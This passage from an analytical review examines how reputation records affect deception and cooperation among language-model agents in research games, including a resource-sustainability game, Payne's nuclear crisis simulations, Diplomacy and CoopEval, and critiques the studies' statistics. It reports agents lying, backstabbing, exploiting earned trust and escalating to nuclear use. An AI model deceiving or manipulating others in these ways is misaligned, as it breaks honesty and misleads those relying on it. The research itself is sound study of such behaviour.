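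The fall in individual survival may be smaller than it looks. If agents in extinct runs counted as dead, survival without declarations could be at most 0.60, because 40% of runs went extinct. The reported figure is 0.65, so the survivors must include agents that were alive when the biosphere ran out, even though they lost. Bertolotti and Roman counted them the same way in their results for the original game.

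Without declarations, the share of agents that were alive at the end with a biosphere left is therefore between 0.25 and 0.60. The lower figure assumes that all twenty agents were still alive in every run that went extinct. With declarations, the range is 0.28 to 0.35. Declarations may have kept many agents from this outcome, or none.

The fall in extinction from 40% to 7% reflects both declarations and the record, since half of the regimes with declarations included the record. Extinction was 13% in regimes with declarations but no record, so declarations alone account for most of the improvement and the record for the rest.

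### What the record changed

The table shows the average results for the five regimes. "Biosphere retained" means the share of the starting stock left at the end of a run.

| Regime | Biosphere retained | Individual survival |
|---|---|---|
| No declarations | 26% | 65% |
| Declarations only | 40% | 26% |
| Declarations and record | 54% | 32% |
| Declarations and permission to lie | 46% | 40% |
| Declarations, permission and record | 61% | 47% |

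The record raised biosphere retention by 14 percentage points when agents had no permission to lie and by 15 when they did. It raised individual survival by 6 and 7 points, respectively. Extinction fell from 13% of runs to none, and every run with the record ended in coexistence. The record hardly changed the number of attacks per run, which was between 312 and 321 without permission to lie and about 345 with it.

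An idle society would retain 48% of the biosphere, averaged over the three stock sizes. Agents with the record retained more than that, and agents with declarations but no record retained slightly less. So the agents with the record must, on average, have ended up with fewer black blocks than they started with, by converting them to green ones or in some other way.

Some of the gain came from fewer runs going extinct, since an extinct run retains nothing. Without the record, the average over the two regimes was 43%. Excluding the 13% of runs that went extinct raises it to about 50%, compared with 57.5% with the record. Roughly half the improvement therefore appeared in runs that would have avoided extinction anyway.

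With the record, more agents survived and more of the biosphere remained, so each surviving agent must have done less damage. Declarations, by contrast, helped the biosphere but left fewer agents. In the invented example of the quiet and the violent society, the resource lasted because most of its consumers were gone.

Permission to lie improved the same outcomes and raised individual survival by 14 and 15 points, about twice as much as the record did. It seems unlikely that lying more helped the agents in itself. The added passage about lying may have changed how they played in general, and if so, the added passage about past truthfulness may have too.

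### Lying continued, but betrayal became rarer

Lies made up 44% of declarations without permission and 65% with it. Most of the increase came from diversions, where an agent names one target and attacks another, which doubled from 17% to 34% of declarations. Apart from a few backstabs, the remaining lies were bluffs, which rose from roughly 26% to 30% of declarations.

The record left the overall rate of lying about the same. It reduced backstabs, but these were rare to begin with, making up between 0.4% and 2% of declarations across the different settings. In theory, a record should reduce lying wherever a liar gains from being believed, and should make bluffs rarer, but neither happened in this experiment.

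One possible reason is that many of these lies were changes of plan, as when an attacker switches to a weaker target. To keep a clean record, agents would have to pass up good opportunities.

Agents may also have gained little from being believed, in which case losing credibility would have done them little harm. There were about eight attacks a turn, and the population shrank from twenty agents to seven, so few agents could safely disarm because of a promise. And if almost every agent's record shows that about half of its declarations were false, one more lie hardly makes an agent stand out.

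Language models also make false statements when they have no obvious reason to. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues placed GPT-5.4 agents in a resource-gathering simulation and never mentioned deception or strategy in the prompts. Agents whose goals were fully aligned deceived in 28.65% of their messages, compared with 21.65% for agents with competing goals. If some of the lies in Bhandary and colleagues' game were of this kind, making lies more harmful to the liar would not have prevented them.

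The low number of backstabs can also mislead, because an agent can commit one only after promising peace, and in such a violent game there may have been few promises to break. Bhandary and colleagues suggest that the models may avoid the worst kind of lie, perhaps because they fear retaliation. But if, for example, 10% of declarations promised peace and 1% were backstabs, one promise in ten would be false, which is a serious risk for a neighbour thinking of leaving itself undefended. Judging that risk requires backstabs as a share of peace promises rather than of all declarations.

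### Why more agents might have survived

Survival was higher and the biosphere healthier, even though there were about as many lies and attacks as before. The study doesn't isolate a cause, but its rules and results make some explanations more plausible than others.

The record may have deterred backstabs, the lies most likely to catch a victim unprepared. If the experiment had 60 runs, as its percentages suggest, each run had about 310 declarations and between one and six backstabs. Preventing a few of them could have saved the one extra agent. However, deterrence doesn't explain the biosphere result, because an agent that escapes a backstab keeps industrial blocks that the attacker would otherwise have seized, and the total drain stays about the same. Deterrence also requires agents to work out that their neighbours can see their record, just as they can see their neighbours'.

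Alternatively, the record may have made agents more wary of everybody. An agent that reads that its neighbours often break their word has a reason to build a larger army. That would help it survive and might also help the biosphere, since a block that produces a red block this turn can't produce a black one. An agent with 5 black, 5 red and 10 green blocks can add 5 red ones without increasing its drain on the biosphere, because its green blocks support up to 10 red ones. Adding 5 black ones instead would double that drain. Larger armies would also be consistent with a roughly constant number of attacks if attackers moved on to other targets.

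General wariness would also explain why permission to lie had similar benefits, since both additions to the prompt draw attention to the fact that declarations might be false. But this explanation depends on agents keeping enough green blocks to support their armies, and it remains a guess without data on how much they armed.

Another possible explanation is that agents used the record to prepare for threats from neighbours that usually carried them out and ignore the rest, which would have freed industry for better uses. But all twenty agents ran on the same model with the same instructions, so their records may have been about equally bad, which would have made them of little help in deciding whom to believe.

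Two tests could separate these explanations. Bhandary and colleagues could compare the size of armies with and without the record, using the block counts they saved for each turn. The second test would need a new experiment in which the program secretly swaps neighbours' truthfulness summaries before showing them to agents.

| Explanation | Armies with the real record | Benefit with a scrambled record |
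|---|---|---|
| Agents fear exposure and commit fewer backstabs | about the same size | remains |
| Agents become wary of everyone | larger | remains |
| Agents learn whom to believe | smaller | disappears |

A scrambled record would also show whether any extra text about honesty has the same effect. This is plausible because the game is sensitive to small changes in the prompt. In the 2025 version, Bertolotti and colleagues found that agents without a prescribed strategy coexisted in 38.78% of runs and went extinct in all the others. When they added a few sentences instructing every agent to favour green blocks and attack only if certain to win, all 50 runs ended in coexistence. The record contains information rather than instructions, but a model may still take it as a hint about how to play.

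Bhandary and colleagues tried to interpret the agents' behaviour by comparing it with that of programmed agents that follow fixed rules. They simulated many societies of programmed agents, choosing each society's production preferences, aggressiveness, attitude to risk and opportunism at random. For each setting of the language-model game, they picked the 1% of simulated societies whose attack rates and block counts over time were closest to those in the game. The best matches clustered around particular values, so simple rules can reproduce the general course of a run. However, the rules did not capture how behaviour changed when the researchers switched on the record or another feature. The comparison therefore can't show whether the record made agents more cautious, made them less greedy or changed them in some other way.

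### Telling agents how much is left

In the main experiment, agents couldn't see how many brown blocks remained. To test the effect of this information, Bhandary and colleagues added one line to the prompt giving the current number. They kept all four switches on, including the record, and ran each condition five times with a starting stock of 2,000 and five times with 10,000.

With 10,000 brown blocks, every run ended in coexistence, but agents that knew the number consumed 4,300 blocks instead of 2,700, so retention fell from 73% to 57%. Bhandary and colleagues attribute this to agents becoming less cautious once they knew the stock was safe. With 2,000 blocks, the information reduced attacks from 284 to 223 per run, but all ten runs ended in extinction, even though the record of kept declarations was on in every one.

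The paper's abstract misreports this result. It lists information about the biosphere among the things that reduce depletion, but in the rich setting, agents with that information depleted more. According to the introduction, the information also reduced lying, but the results show a lying rate of 65% to 70% with and without it. Only the kinds of lie changed, with fewer diversions and more bluffs when agents had the information.

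The extinctions at 2,000 matter for judging the record. An idle society with that much biosphere would last 20 turns, so the agents would have had to replace most of their black blocks quickly, and knowing who keeps their word doesn't make anyone do that. The drop in extinctions from 13% to none comes from worlds with at least three times as much biosphere, where the agents needed much less restraint to survive.

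### How strong the evidence is

The text of the results gives percentages of runs, so the counts here are reconstructed from those. If the groups with and without the record were the same size, the smallest total that fits the percentages is 60 runs, or five for each combination of the four regimes with declarations and the three stock sizes. That would mean 4 extinctions in 30 runs without the record and none in 30 with it.

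If four extinctions were distributed at random among 60 runs, all four would occur in the same group of 30 about 11% of the time. This is the two-sided p-value of Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, and researchers usually want it below 5%. The fall in extinction may well be real, but this experiment would be too small to establish it. At the same rates, 45 runs per group would give 6 extinctions against none and a p-value of about 3%.

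On the same reconstruction, the regime without declarations had 6 extinctions in 15 runs, compared with 4 in all 60 runs with declarations, which gives a p-value of about 0.003. However, this comparison includes the benefits of the record in the effect of declarations. Excluding the runs with the record leaves 6 in 15 against 4 in 30, and the p-value rises to about 0.06.

Bhandary and colleagues analysed about 18,700 pairs of a declaration and the action that followed, a figure that doesn't fit the reconstruction easily. Sixty runs with some 330 attacks each would contain about 19,800 attacks, which is more than the number of pairs, and many pairs involved no attack. Attacks on the first turn have no earlier declaration to match, but there can be at most 1,200 of those. Either agents often attacked without having made a usable declaration, or the number of runs was different.

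The reported average for all runs with declarations is also inconsistent with the averages for the four regimes. Overall, these runs reportedly retained 42.3% of the biosphere, but the regimes retained 40%, 54%, 46% and 61%, which average about 50%. Unequal group sizes can't explain the gap, because retention of 42.3% would require most runs to come from the regimes without the record, and average individual survival could then be at most 0.33, while the study reports 0.35. At least one of these numbers must be wrong or come from a different set of runs. The comparison between no declarations and declarations relies on the 42.3%, so it is less reliable than the comparison with and without the record, which uses the four separate averages.

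The gains in biosphere and survival are better evidence that the record has an effect than the extinctions are, because they are almost the same size with and without permission to lie. The researchers ran the two permission settings on different computers but varied the record on both, so a difference between the computers could distort the effect of permission but not that of the record. Still, repetition within one experiment is weaker evidence than a replication by another team would be.

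These results come from one model in one game, and other research suggests that the model and the game both matter. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 in six games. In each of ten rounds, groups of five agents planned privately, announced an action and then acted. When all five ran on the same model, the share of broken announcements ranged from 0% for Claude in a game where the group's reward depends on the lowest effort by any member to 98.6% for Llama in a game where agents choose whether to visit a bar that may be crowded. Llama broke only 10.2% of its announcements in a fishing game. The 44% rate that Bhandary and colleagues found for gpt-5-mini could be very different in another game.

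Shi and colleagues also found that a high rate of lying can be harmless. In a game where five diners split the bill, each gains by ordering the expensive meal, but all do better if everybody orders the cheap one. Llama agents broke 98.4% of their announcements, mostly by announcing the expensive meal and then ordering the cheap one. They earned an average of 2.99 points, close to the 3 points for complete cooperation. GPT-5.2 agents broke 96.7% of theirs, but all ordered the expensive meal and earned 2 points.

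Unlike Bhandary and colleagues, they asked agents directly about trust. After every round, each agent rated the others from 1 to 5, and the program added these ratings to the next round's prompt. Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round of the dinner game, but only 6% in the second and between 12% and 28% after that. Their average trust rose from 1.00 to 2.92. Among the GPT-5.2 agents, which kept lying, it stayed between about 1.0 and 1.2. So these agents' stated trust responded to whether others kept their word. But every group saw the ratings and the full results of each round, so the experiment can't show how much trust would have changed without that information.

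A rating is also only a statement, so an agent may rate a neighbour 4 out of 5 and still arm against it. A better measure of trust in the sustainability game would be how many red blocks an agent keeps when a well-armed neighbour has promised peace, and whether it keeps fewer if that neighbour has a good record. Bhandary and colleagues report how often agents told the truth, but not whether their neighbours believed them.

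## Crisis games in which every announcement can be checked against the move

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through simulated crises. He recorded what the agents announced, what they did and how far their opponents believed them. Each player's prompt included a running log of the other's declarations and moves. Every game used the log, so there is no way to tell from the tournament what difference it made. With every broken declaration on record, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games.

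### The rules

Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One player led State Alpha, which had more warheads and better technology, and the other led State Beta, which had the larger army. On each turn, both players chose one of 30 actions at the same time. Payne placed these on a scale from complete surrender (−95) through a diplomatic protest (3), a full-scale conventional assault (80) and a limited nuclear strike (450) to all-out nuclear war (1,000). The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the numbers.

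Territory then shifted towards the player who had chosen the higher action, in proportion to the gap. A player who moved the balance by 5 points won at once. Otherwise, whoever was ahead at the end won. One side's gain was always the other's loss, so the game was not a social dilemma like the shared lake. Two players who trusted each other and stood down would spare their armies, but neither would get closer to winning.

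Before acting, each model wrote an assessment of the crisis, rated its opponent's credibility and predicted the opponent's next action. It then made a declaration, which Payne calls a signal, and privately chose an action that could differ from the declaration.

### What the players could remember

Each prompt listed the opponent's declarations and actions over the last five turns, with a label for each pair. The list was therefore both a word-deed record and an action record. In Payne's example, a state declares conventional military pressure two turns in a row. On the first turn it applies that pressure, and the program labels the turn a match. On the second it moves nuclear weapons forward, and the program labels this a major escalation beyond the signal.

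The program separately stored major betrayals, which were turns on which a player went far beyond its declaration and acted at the nuclear level. These stayed in the opponent's prompt after the five turns, each with a "memory" percentage that shrank by about 15% a turn, to 52% after four turns and 20% after ten. Payne took the idea from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's work on how intense moments dominate human memory. However, the percentage is only a number in the prompt, and nothing forces the model to give a betrayal marked 20% less weight than one marked 85%.

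The game kept no such store for bluffs. A player that threatened a nuclear strike and then held back could have a clean list again five turns later, so a bluff reduced its credibility only temporarily, as in Sartori's theory of diplomacy.

An action at the nuclear level (125 or above) could also escalate by accident, with a chance of 5%, 10% or 15% depending on whether the player had rated the risk of miscalculation as low, medium or high. When an accident happened, the program replaced the chosen action with one that was one to three steps higher. It told the player who had chosen the action, but the opponent saw only the result. Accidents happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games. They could make an honest player look like a liar. The prompts mentioned that players could explain accidents, but no player told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended. Opponents attributed the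 accidents to the other player's character. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote of "a consistent escalation bias".

Payne gives conflicting descriptions of when players see each other's declarations. In one passage, opponents see a declaration within the turn and must decide whether to trust it before seeing the move. In another, a player sees the opponent's declaration only on the next turn, alongside the action. If players see declarations before the move, a false one can mislead them immediately, as in Bhandary and colleagues' game. If they see declarations afterwards, a declaration comes too late to warn or deceive anyone about the move it describes, and it matters only as part of the record.

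### Who kept their word and who was believed

Payne counted a declaration as matched if the action came within 50 points of it.

| | Claude | GPT-5.2 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action matched the declaration | 71.7% | 75.3% | 50.0% |
| Action went further | 17.8% | 9.9% | 24.2% |
| Action fell short | 10.5% | 14.8% | 25.8% |
| Opponents rated its declarations highly credible | 51% | 52% | 21% |
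| Opponents rated its declarations not credible | 8% | 9% | 21% |

How much a model was believed roughly matched how often it kept its word. The two models that usually kept their word got the top rating about half the time, and Gemini got it about a fifth of the time. If the match rates use the action as changed by any accident, as Payne's turn-by-turn listing of one game does, accidents could account for up to 7 percentage points of the overall mismatch rate.

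These ratings came partly from the log and partly from the personalities Payne gave the leaders. The prompts described Alpha's president as cautious and intellectual, and Beta's premier as unpredictable and cunning. Alpha's intelligence briefing described its opponent as erratic, prone to dramatic gestures and dangerously tolerant of risk. When GPT-5.2 assessed Gemini, it wrote of "erratic, dramatic gestures and dangerously high risk tolerance", nearly copying the briefing. In another game, Claude, playing Beta, referred to its own "unpredictable reputation" on turn 1, before there was any record. Every model played both roles, so the briefings probably don't explain the differences between models, but they make it hard to tell how much of any single rating came from the log.

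### Reliable when little was at stake

Payne writes in *shall we play a game*, a King's College London feature for general readers, that the models "actively cultivate reputations, then exploit them". His main example is Claude.

| Level of Claude's action | Matched the declaration | Fell short | Went further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 200 | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| 200 to 500 | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| Above 500 | 40% | 0% | 60% |

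This looks like the behaviour in Sobel's theory, where a player earns trust when little is at stake and exploits it when betrayal brings the largest gain. The log contained enough for opponents to notice this, but according to Payne they failed to adapt, possibly in part because most of the entries were reassuring. For the three match rates to average 71.7%, about three quarters of Claude's actions must have been in the lowest band. An opponent who trusted Claude's overall record would have been right on most turns but wrong on many of the turns that decided the game. A match rate for nuclear-level actions alone would have been a better guide, but the models had to work it out from a few entries.

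The pattern is probably weaker than the table suggests, because the 50-point allowance is more lenient at the bottom of the scale. A state that declares limited sanctions (20) and then shells the border (60) still counts as keeping its word. From 125 upwards, neighbouring steps are at least 50 points apart, so even the smallest departure counts as a mismatch. Payne also appears to have sorted the turns by Claude's actions rather than its declarations. That favours the same result, since an action near the top of the scale leaves little room for a declaration above it. The two upper bands are also small, together holding about 45 of Claude's roughly 190 actions.

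The evidence of a plan is also weaker than Payne implies. He quotes a statement in which Claude supposedly admits to the strategy, but there Claude is explaining, as the prompt required, why it is going beyond the action it *predicted from its opponent*. It doesn't mention going beyond its own declaration. On that turn Claude had declared a forward deployment of nuclear weapons (175) and then threatened the other side's cities (850). This was turn 40, which the players knew was the last, so even a player with no long-term plan would have had reason to break its word.

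### Trusted to hold back

In the games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its matches against other models, while Claude won all six of its own. GPT-5.2's average action was 78 on the scale and Claude's was 187. Payne concludes that opponents believed GPT-5.2 would do what it said, and that they attacked because it reliably held back.

He supports this with a rating of *resolve*, meaning whether a player follows through on its threats and stated goals. Opponents rated GPT-5.2's resolve highly credible 51% of the time across all its games, more than any other model's. In the games without a deadline, however, the figure was 43%, slightly below Claude's 46%. The two models had opposite results despite being almost equally credible, so the difference must lie in what opponents believed they would do, or in something other than credibility.

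GPT-5.2 also issued 241 conditional threats ("if you do this, I will do that"), compared with Claude's 34, and often failed to act on them. Claude called it a systematic bluffer. An opponent could learn from the log that GPT-5.2 kept its promises of restraint and often didn't carry out its threats. Either pattern would lead the opponent to predict that GPT-5.2 will do little, but a single credibility rating can't show that the first is honesty and the second is lying.

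Following through on threats doesn't seem to have helped much either. Opponents reduced their escalation after 29% of Claude's conditional threats and 27% of GPT-5.2's. If being believed had helped the threatening player much, the gap should have been wider.

The scoring rule alone may explain GPT-5.2's defeats. Territory went to whoever chose the higher action, so a restrained player lost territory to an aggressive one whether or not its opponent had predicted the restraint. To test whether a record of restraint invites attack, Payne would have to have the same opponents play GPT-5.2 with the log hidden and see whether they escalated less.

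Rules had a similar influence in another war game. *Age of LLM* (2026) reports frequent nuclear launches in 54 two-player matches among 15 models. It attributes the launches largely to rules that let players launch secretly and simultaneously, and to a prompt that stressed victory. The players sent each other many diplomatic messages but accepted a peace offer only once.

### Three turns before a deadline

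Under a deadline, GPT-5.2 won six of its eight games against other models, and its average action rose to 200. Opponents that had learned to predict restraint failed to anticipate the change. In Payne's most detailed example, GPT-5.2 was behind on territory against Gemini in the Regime Survival scenario, which had a limit of 20 turns.

| Turn | GPT-5.2 declared | GPT-5.2 chose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
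| 17 | moving nuclear weapons forward (175) | the same (175) | 175 |
| 18 | a nuclear threat (350) | a conventional assault (80) | 80 |
| 19 | several tactical nuclear strikes (725) | the same (725) | all-out nuclear war (1,000), by accident |

Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would make an all-out conventional effort on turn 19. It cited GPT-5.2's pattern of "say-do" gaps and predicted that Gemini's nuclear superiority would deter GPT-5.2 from crossing the nuclear threshold. This prediction was reasonable given the log, which included the bluff on turn 18.

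Payne describes the strike as GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation. But its declaration and its choice on turn 19 were identical, so it didn't lie by the definition used here. The accident created the whole gap of 275 points by raising the action three steps, the most the rule allows. (Payne writes in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, but his main text gives its choice as 725.) GPT-5.2 did escalate from a conventional assault to a nuclear campaign in one turn, but it announced that escalation.

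The case is closer to the problem Sartori describes, in which a state that has bluffed can't get others to believe a true threat. If Gemini saw the declaration in time, it ignored an accurate warning. If declarations arrived only with the following turn, Gemini had only the earlier record to go on, which was misleading. If the game had continued, the log would have listed GPT-5.2's honest threat as a major betrayal.

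Claude made similar mistakes. In a 15-turn contest over mineral deposits, it noted that GPT-5.2's moves had matched its signals on all five listed turns, each time with a conventional assault, and predicted another. On the last turn, GPT-5.2 used a nuclear weapon and won. On turn 11 of a 12-turn standoff, Claude was close to outright victory and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won.

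These forecasts were based on turns when GPT-5.2 still had time to recover. In theory, players should give a record less weight near the end of a game, and Claude and Gemini could have done so because both sides knew the deadline. They did adjust somewhat, rating GPT-5.2's resolve highly credible 67% of the time in games with a deadline, compared with 43% in games without one.

The evidence that the deadline itself changed GPT-5.2's behavior is suggestive at best. No wins in four games against six in eight gives a p-value of about 0.06 on Fisher's exact test, even if the games are treated as independent. The scenarios also differed in much more than their time limits. In one with a deadline, players read that success required decisive nuclear action. In Regime Survival, they read that the losing leaders faced imprisonment or execution and that "all options must be considered". Payne mentions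 early rounds in which GPT-5.2 held back in the first-strike scenario while the deadline was not enforced, which would suggest that the deadline mattered, but his list of games without a deadline doesn't include that scenario. Playing each scenario with and without a time limit would isolate the deadline's effect.

### Does mutual credibility speed up conflict?

Payne states in the abstract that high mutual credibility accelerated conflict instead of deterring it. This claim is based on the games in which each model played itself.

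| Players | Mutual credibility | First nuclear step | Length | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and Claude | high | turn 4 | 7 turns | rising power against declining power |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | high | turn 6 | 40 turns | test of an alliance |
| Gemini and Gemini | low | turn 1 | 9 turns | contest over minerals, with a deadline |

The two pairs with high credibility produced the shortest and the longest of these games. The pair with low credibility took the first nuclear step soonest and finished almost as fast as Claude. Each pair played only one game, each in a different scenario, so the table doesn't support a general rule about credibility and speed.

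Even the nuclear steps are not comparable. According to Payne, the Claude players had used nuclear weapons by turn 4. The GPT-5.2 players never went beyond announcing that they were considering such weapons (125), so they must have made that announcement on turn 6.

Credibility may make players more confident in whatever they already expect of each other. This more modest idea fits all the games, though they don't prove it. Greater confidence would give two players who expect escalation a reason to strike early, and let two who expect restraint wait. The GPT-5.2 pair came closest to peace of any in the tournament, and after 40 turns the balance had moved by only 0.48 of the 5 points needed for victory. But other matches in the alliance scenario ended after 16 and 19 turns, with much higher escalation, so the model mattered at least as much as the setting. It is unknown whether the GPT-5.2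 players would have shown as much restraint without the log.

A repeat of the same game might also have gone differently. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models many variations of 76 escalation scenarios and asked every question five times. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the questions. For 21% of the questions, GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. If answers to a single question vary that much, one 40-turn game is unlikely to be typical of a model.

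### How much the wording of a prompt matters

Jensen and colleagues added sentences to the prompt stating that a country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was an option. The share of nuclear answers rose by 4.2 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and by 4.1 and 8.3 points for two other models, but did not change significantly for the remaining five. The choice of country had a larger effect. Averaged over the models, 31% of answers were nuclear when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. Payne's invented leaders are therefore a serious complication, since who a model is told to represent may influence it more than what is at stake.

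Instructions to reason in writing can have an even greater effect. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models decide once whether to destroy an opponent that couldn't retaliate. Launching guaranteed victory. In a version where the player was winning anyway, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of 30 runs. The rate rose to 93% when Touchent added an instruction to write out all its analysis in English, but was 37% when the instruction specified Japanese. Payne's players also had to write long analyses before every move, which may have made some of them more aggressive. GPT-5.2, which was restrained in Payne's games without a deadline, launched in at least 93% of runs in every condition Touchent tried.

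Written reasoning can also reduce escalation if the prompt directs it that way. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, had a small Mistral model play eight countries over 14 simulated days, with ten runs per condition. Asking the model to write down strategies for de-escalation before acting cut the average escalation score by 57%. Asking it to balance its objectives against the risk of provoking others cut the score by 28%. Making its replies less random, without changing the prompt, cut the score by up to 48%. Giving it a short summary of research on how conflicts escalate cut the score by only 8%.

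The summary is the closest of these to a reputation record, because it gives the model information without instructions for using it. One small model is weak evidence, but the result suggests that a log might have more effect if agents were also prompted to consider how their next move would affect their own credibility.

### Promises and orders in Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy provides a comparison with more than two players. Seven powers negotiate, then all submit their orders at once, and nothing binds them to their promises. Meta's program Cicero, built for this game in 2022, generally sent messages that matched its plans. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, explains that this was strategic, because each lie makes the other player less likely to trust you later.

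General-purpose models are less careful. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, compared messages with orders for four models, each playing France in eight games. (This is a different Duffy from the one who studied promises with Feltovich.) One copy of GPT-4o picked out a promise from France's messages, and a second judged whether France's next orders kept it. The models broke between 35.2% and 51.2% of their promises on average.

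| Promises broken | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Qwen3 | Mistral-Small | Kimi-K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To stay out of someone's way | 10.4% | 25.3% | 23.2% | 29.9% |
| Not to attack, or to defend | 18.9% | 34.1% | 28.7% | 49.3% |
| To join an attack | 59.8% | 62.3% | 78.1% | 61.6% |
| To support another unit | 65.8% | 74.4% | 76.0% | 71.8% |

Gemini-2.5-Flash, with the best average, was fairly safe to leave alone and a poor partner in an attack.

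Duffy and colleagues suggest that models break the promises that would most limit their freedom. But a player can often keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, whereas a promise of support requires a correct order in the right place. Between 6% and 14% of the models' orders were invalid, support orders were a particular problem, and the judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise. Some of the apparent betrayals must therefore have been mistakes. In a check of the judging on 50 messages, different runs of GPT-4o agreed 84% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after accounting for chance.

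The rates also can't show the effect of a reputation record, because players had the same kinds of information in every game. Their prompts included earlier orders and a private diary but no list of kept and broken promises, so players had to check for themselves whether a power such as France had kept its word.

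## Games in which agents see past actions but no promises

Payne's players and the models in Diplomacy could judge one another by what they said as well as what they did. When agents make no declarations, they can't lie, and they can judge one another only by a record of past actions. A reader of that record can't distinguish an agent that defected openly from one that broke a promise, a distinction that mattered in Duffy and Feltovich's laboratory. Researchers can still test whether agents cooperate more when future partners will see what they did.

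*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of record with other ways of getting language models to cooperate. Agents that could see their partners' past actions cooperated more than agents playing a single game, but much less than theory allows. Two other studies from 2026 found that models treat partners with a good reputation far better than those with a bad one. These results can be consistent, because agents may pay close attention to records and still not cooperate much.

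### Why cooperation should pay

Tewolde and colleagues used six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. In the reputation games, each agent met randomly chosen partners every round and saw the results of those partners' last three games. The researchers told the agents to maximise their total points. They also told them that future partners would see their actions and that each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another.

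In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. With an 80% chance of continuing after each round, a game lasts five rounds on average, so an agent can expect 10 points from lasting cooperation. If it defects in the first round and every later partner punishes it, it can expect 3 points from that round and 1 from each of the other four, for a total of 7. Given such punishment, cooperation is better whenever the chance of another round is above 50%.

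The agents saw only three rounds of history, so partners might punish a defection only while it is visible. Even in that case, the defector gains 1 point but loses about 1.95 over the next three rounds, so cooperation still earns more points.

Tewolde and colleagues prove a theorem about games that have a *Nash equilibrium* and another outcome that every player prefers. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The prisoner's dilemma is an example, because its only equilibrium when played once is mutual defection, and both players prefer mutual cooperation. If another round is likely enough and agents can see full histories, including those of their partners' earlier partners, then the repeated game has an equilibrium that delivers the better payoffs. This equilibrium is *subgame perfect*, meaning that the strategies remain best replies after any sequence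 of moves, so no agent could gain by withholding the punishments that sustain it.

The proof for games with changing partners relies on standing, a rule under which an agent loses its good standing only by defecting against another agent in good standing. Three rounds of history are not enough to apply this rule reliably. For short records, the researchers prove only that cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium, and such an equilibrium may depend on threats that no agent would want to carry out.

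The theorem also doesn't rule out bad equilibria. Universal defection remains subgame perfect, because if everyone else defects regardless of the record, an agent that cooperates gets 0 instead of 1 and gains nothing from its good reputation.

As in Sigmund's model, the outcome may depend on how many agents are willing to cooperate at the start. Suppose everyone in a large population starts with a good record, a share *p* cooperates with anyone who has a good record, and the rest always defect. A defector can expect 1 + 2*p* points in the first round and 1 in each of the four later rounds, or 5 + 2*p* in total. Under the standing rule, a cooperator can refuse to cooperate with known defectors without losing its good record. It can expect 2*p* points in the first round and 1 + *p* in each later round, or 4 + 6*p* in total, which is more than a defector gets if *p* is above 25%.

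If readers instead treat every defection as bad, as in image scoring, the cooperator must cooperate with defectors too. Its expected total is then only 10p points, and p must be above 62.5%. In theory, information about partners' partners should therefore make cooperation much easier to establish.

### What the agents did

Tewolde and colleagues used three other games. In the *public goods game*, each of three players keeps a point or contributes it, and the program multiplies the contributions by 1.5 and divides them equally among all three. In the *traveller's dilemma*, two players each pick a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both players get that many points. Otherwise, the player who picked the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets the lower number minus 2, so each player wants to pick a number just below the other's. In the *trust game*, player 1 decides whether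 to invest while player 2 decides whether to share the proceeds.

The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 is what agents would get if everyone defected and 1 is what they would get if everyone cooperated.

| | All four games | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single game, no mechanism | 0.072 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Changing partners, with their histories | 0.321 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
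| The same, plus their partners' histories | 0.227 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| Fixed partners | 0.587 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| Mediators | 0.695 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, these scores equal the share of cooperative choices, with early rounds counting more. Agents that saw their partners' histories therefore cooperated 41% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma and 17% in the public goods game. The trust game's score measures only how often player 1 invested, because the two players together get 20 points whenever player 1 invests, even if player 2 keeps everything, and 8 points otherwise. A score of 0.67 means that player 1 invested about two thirds of the time, but not that player 2 gave anything back.

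The strength of the incentive doesn't explain the differences between the games. In the traveller's dilemma, undercutting a partner who picks 5 gains 1 point and loses 5.9 if later partners punish it for three rounds, yet the record helped least in this game. Player 2 in the trust game can gain 10 points by keeping the proceeds and would lose 11.7, a much narrower margin, but player 1 usually invested. Agents that calculated like the ones in the theorem would have found cooperation easiest in the traveller's dilemma, out of the four games.

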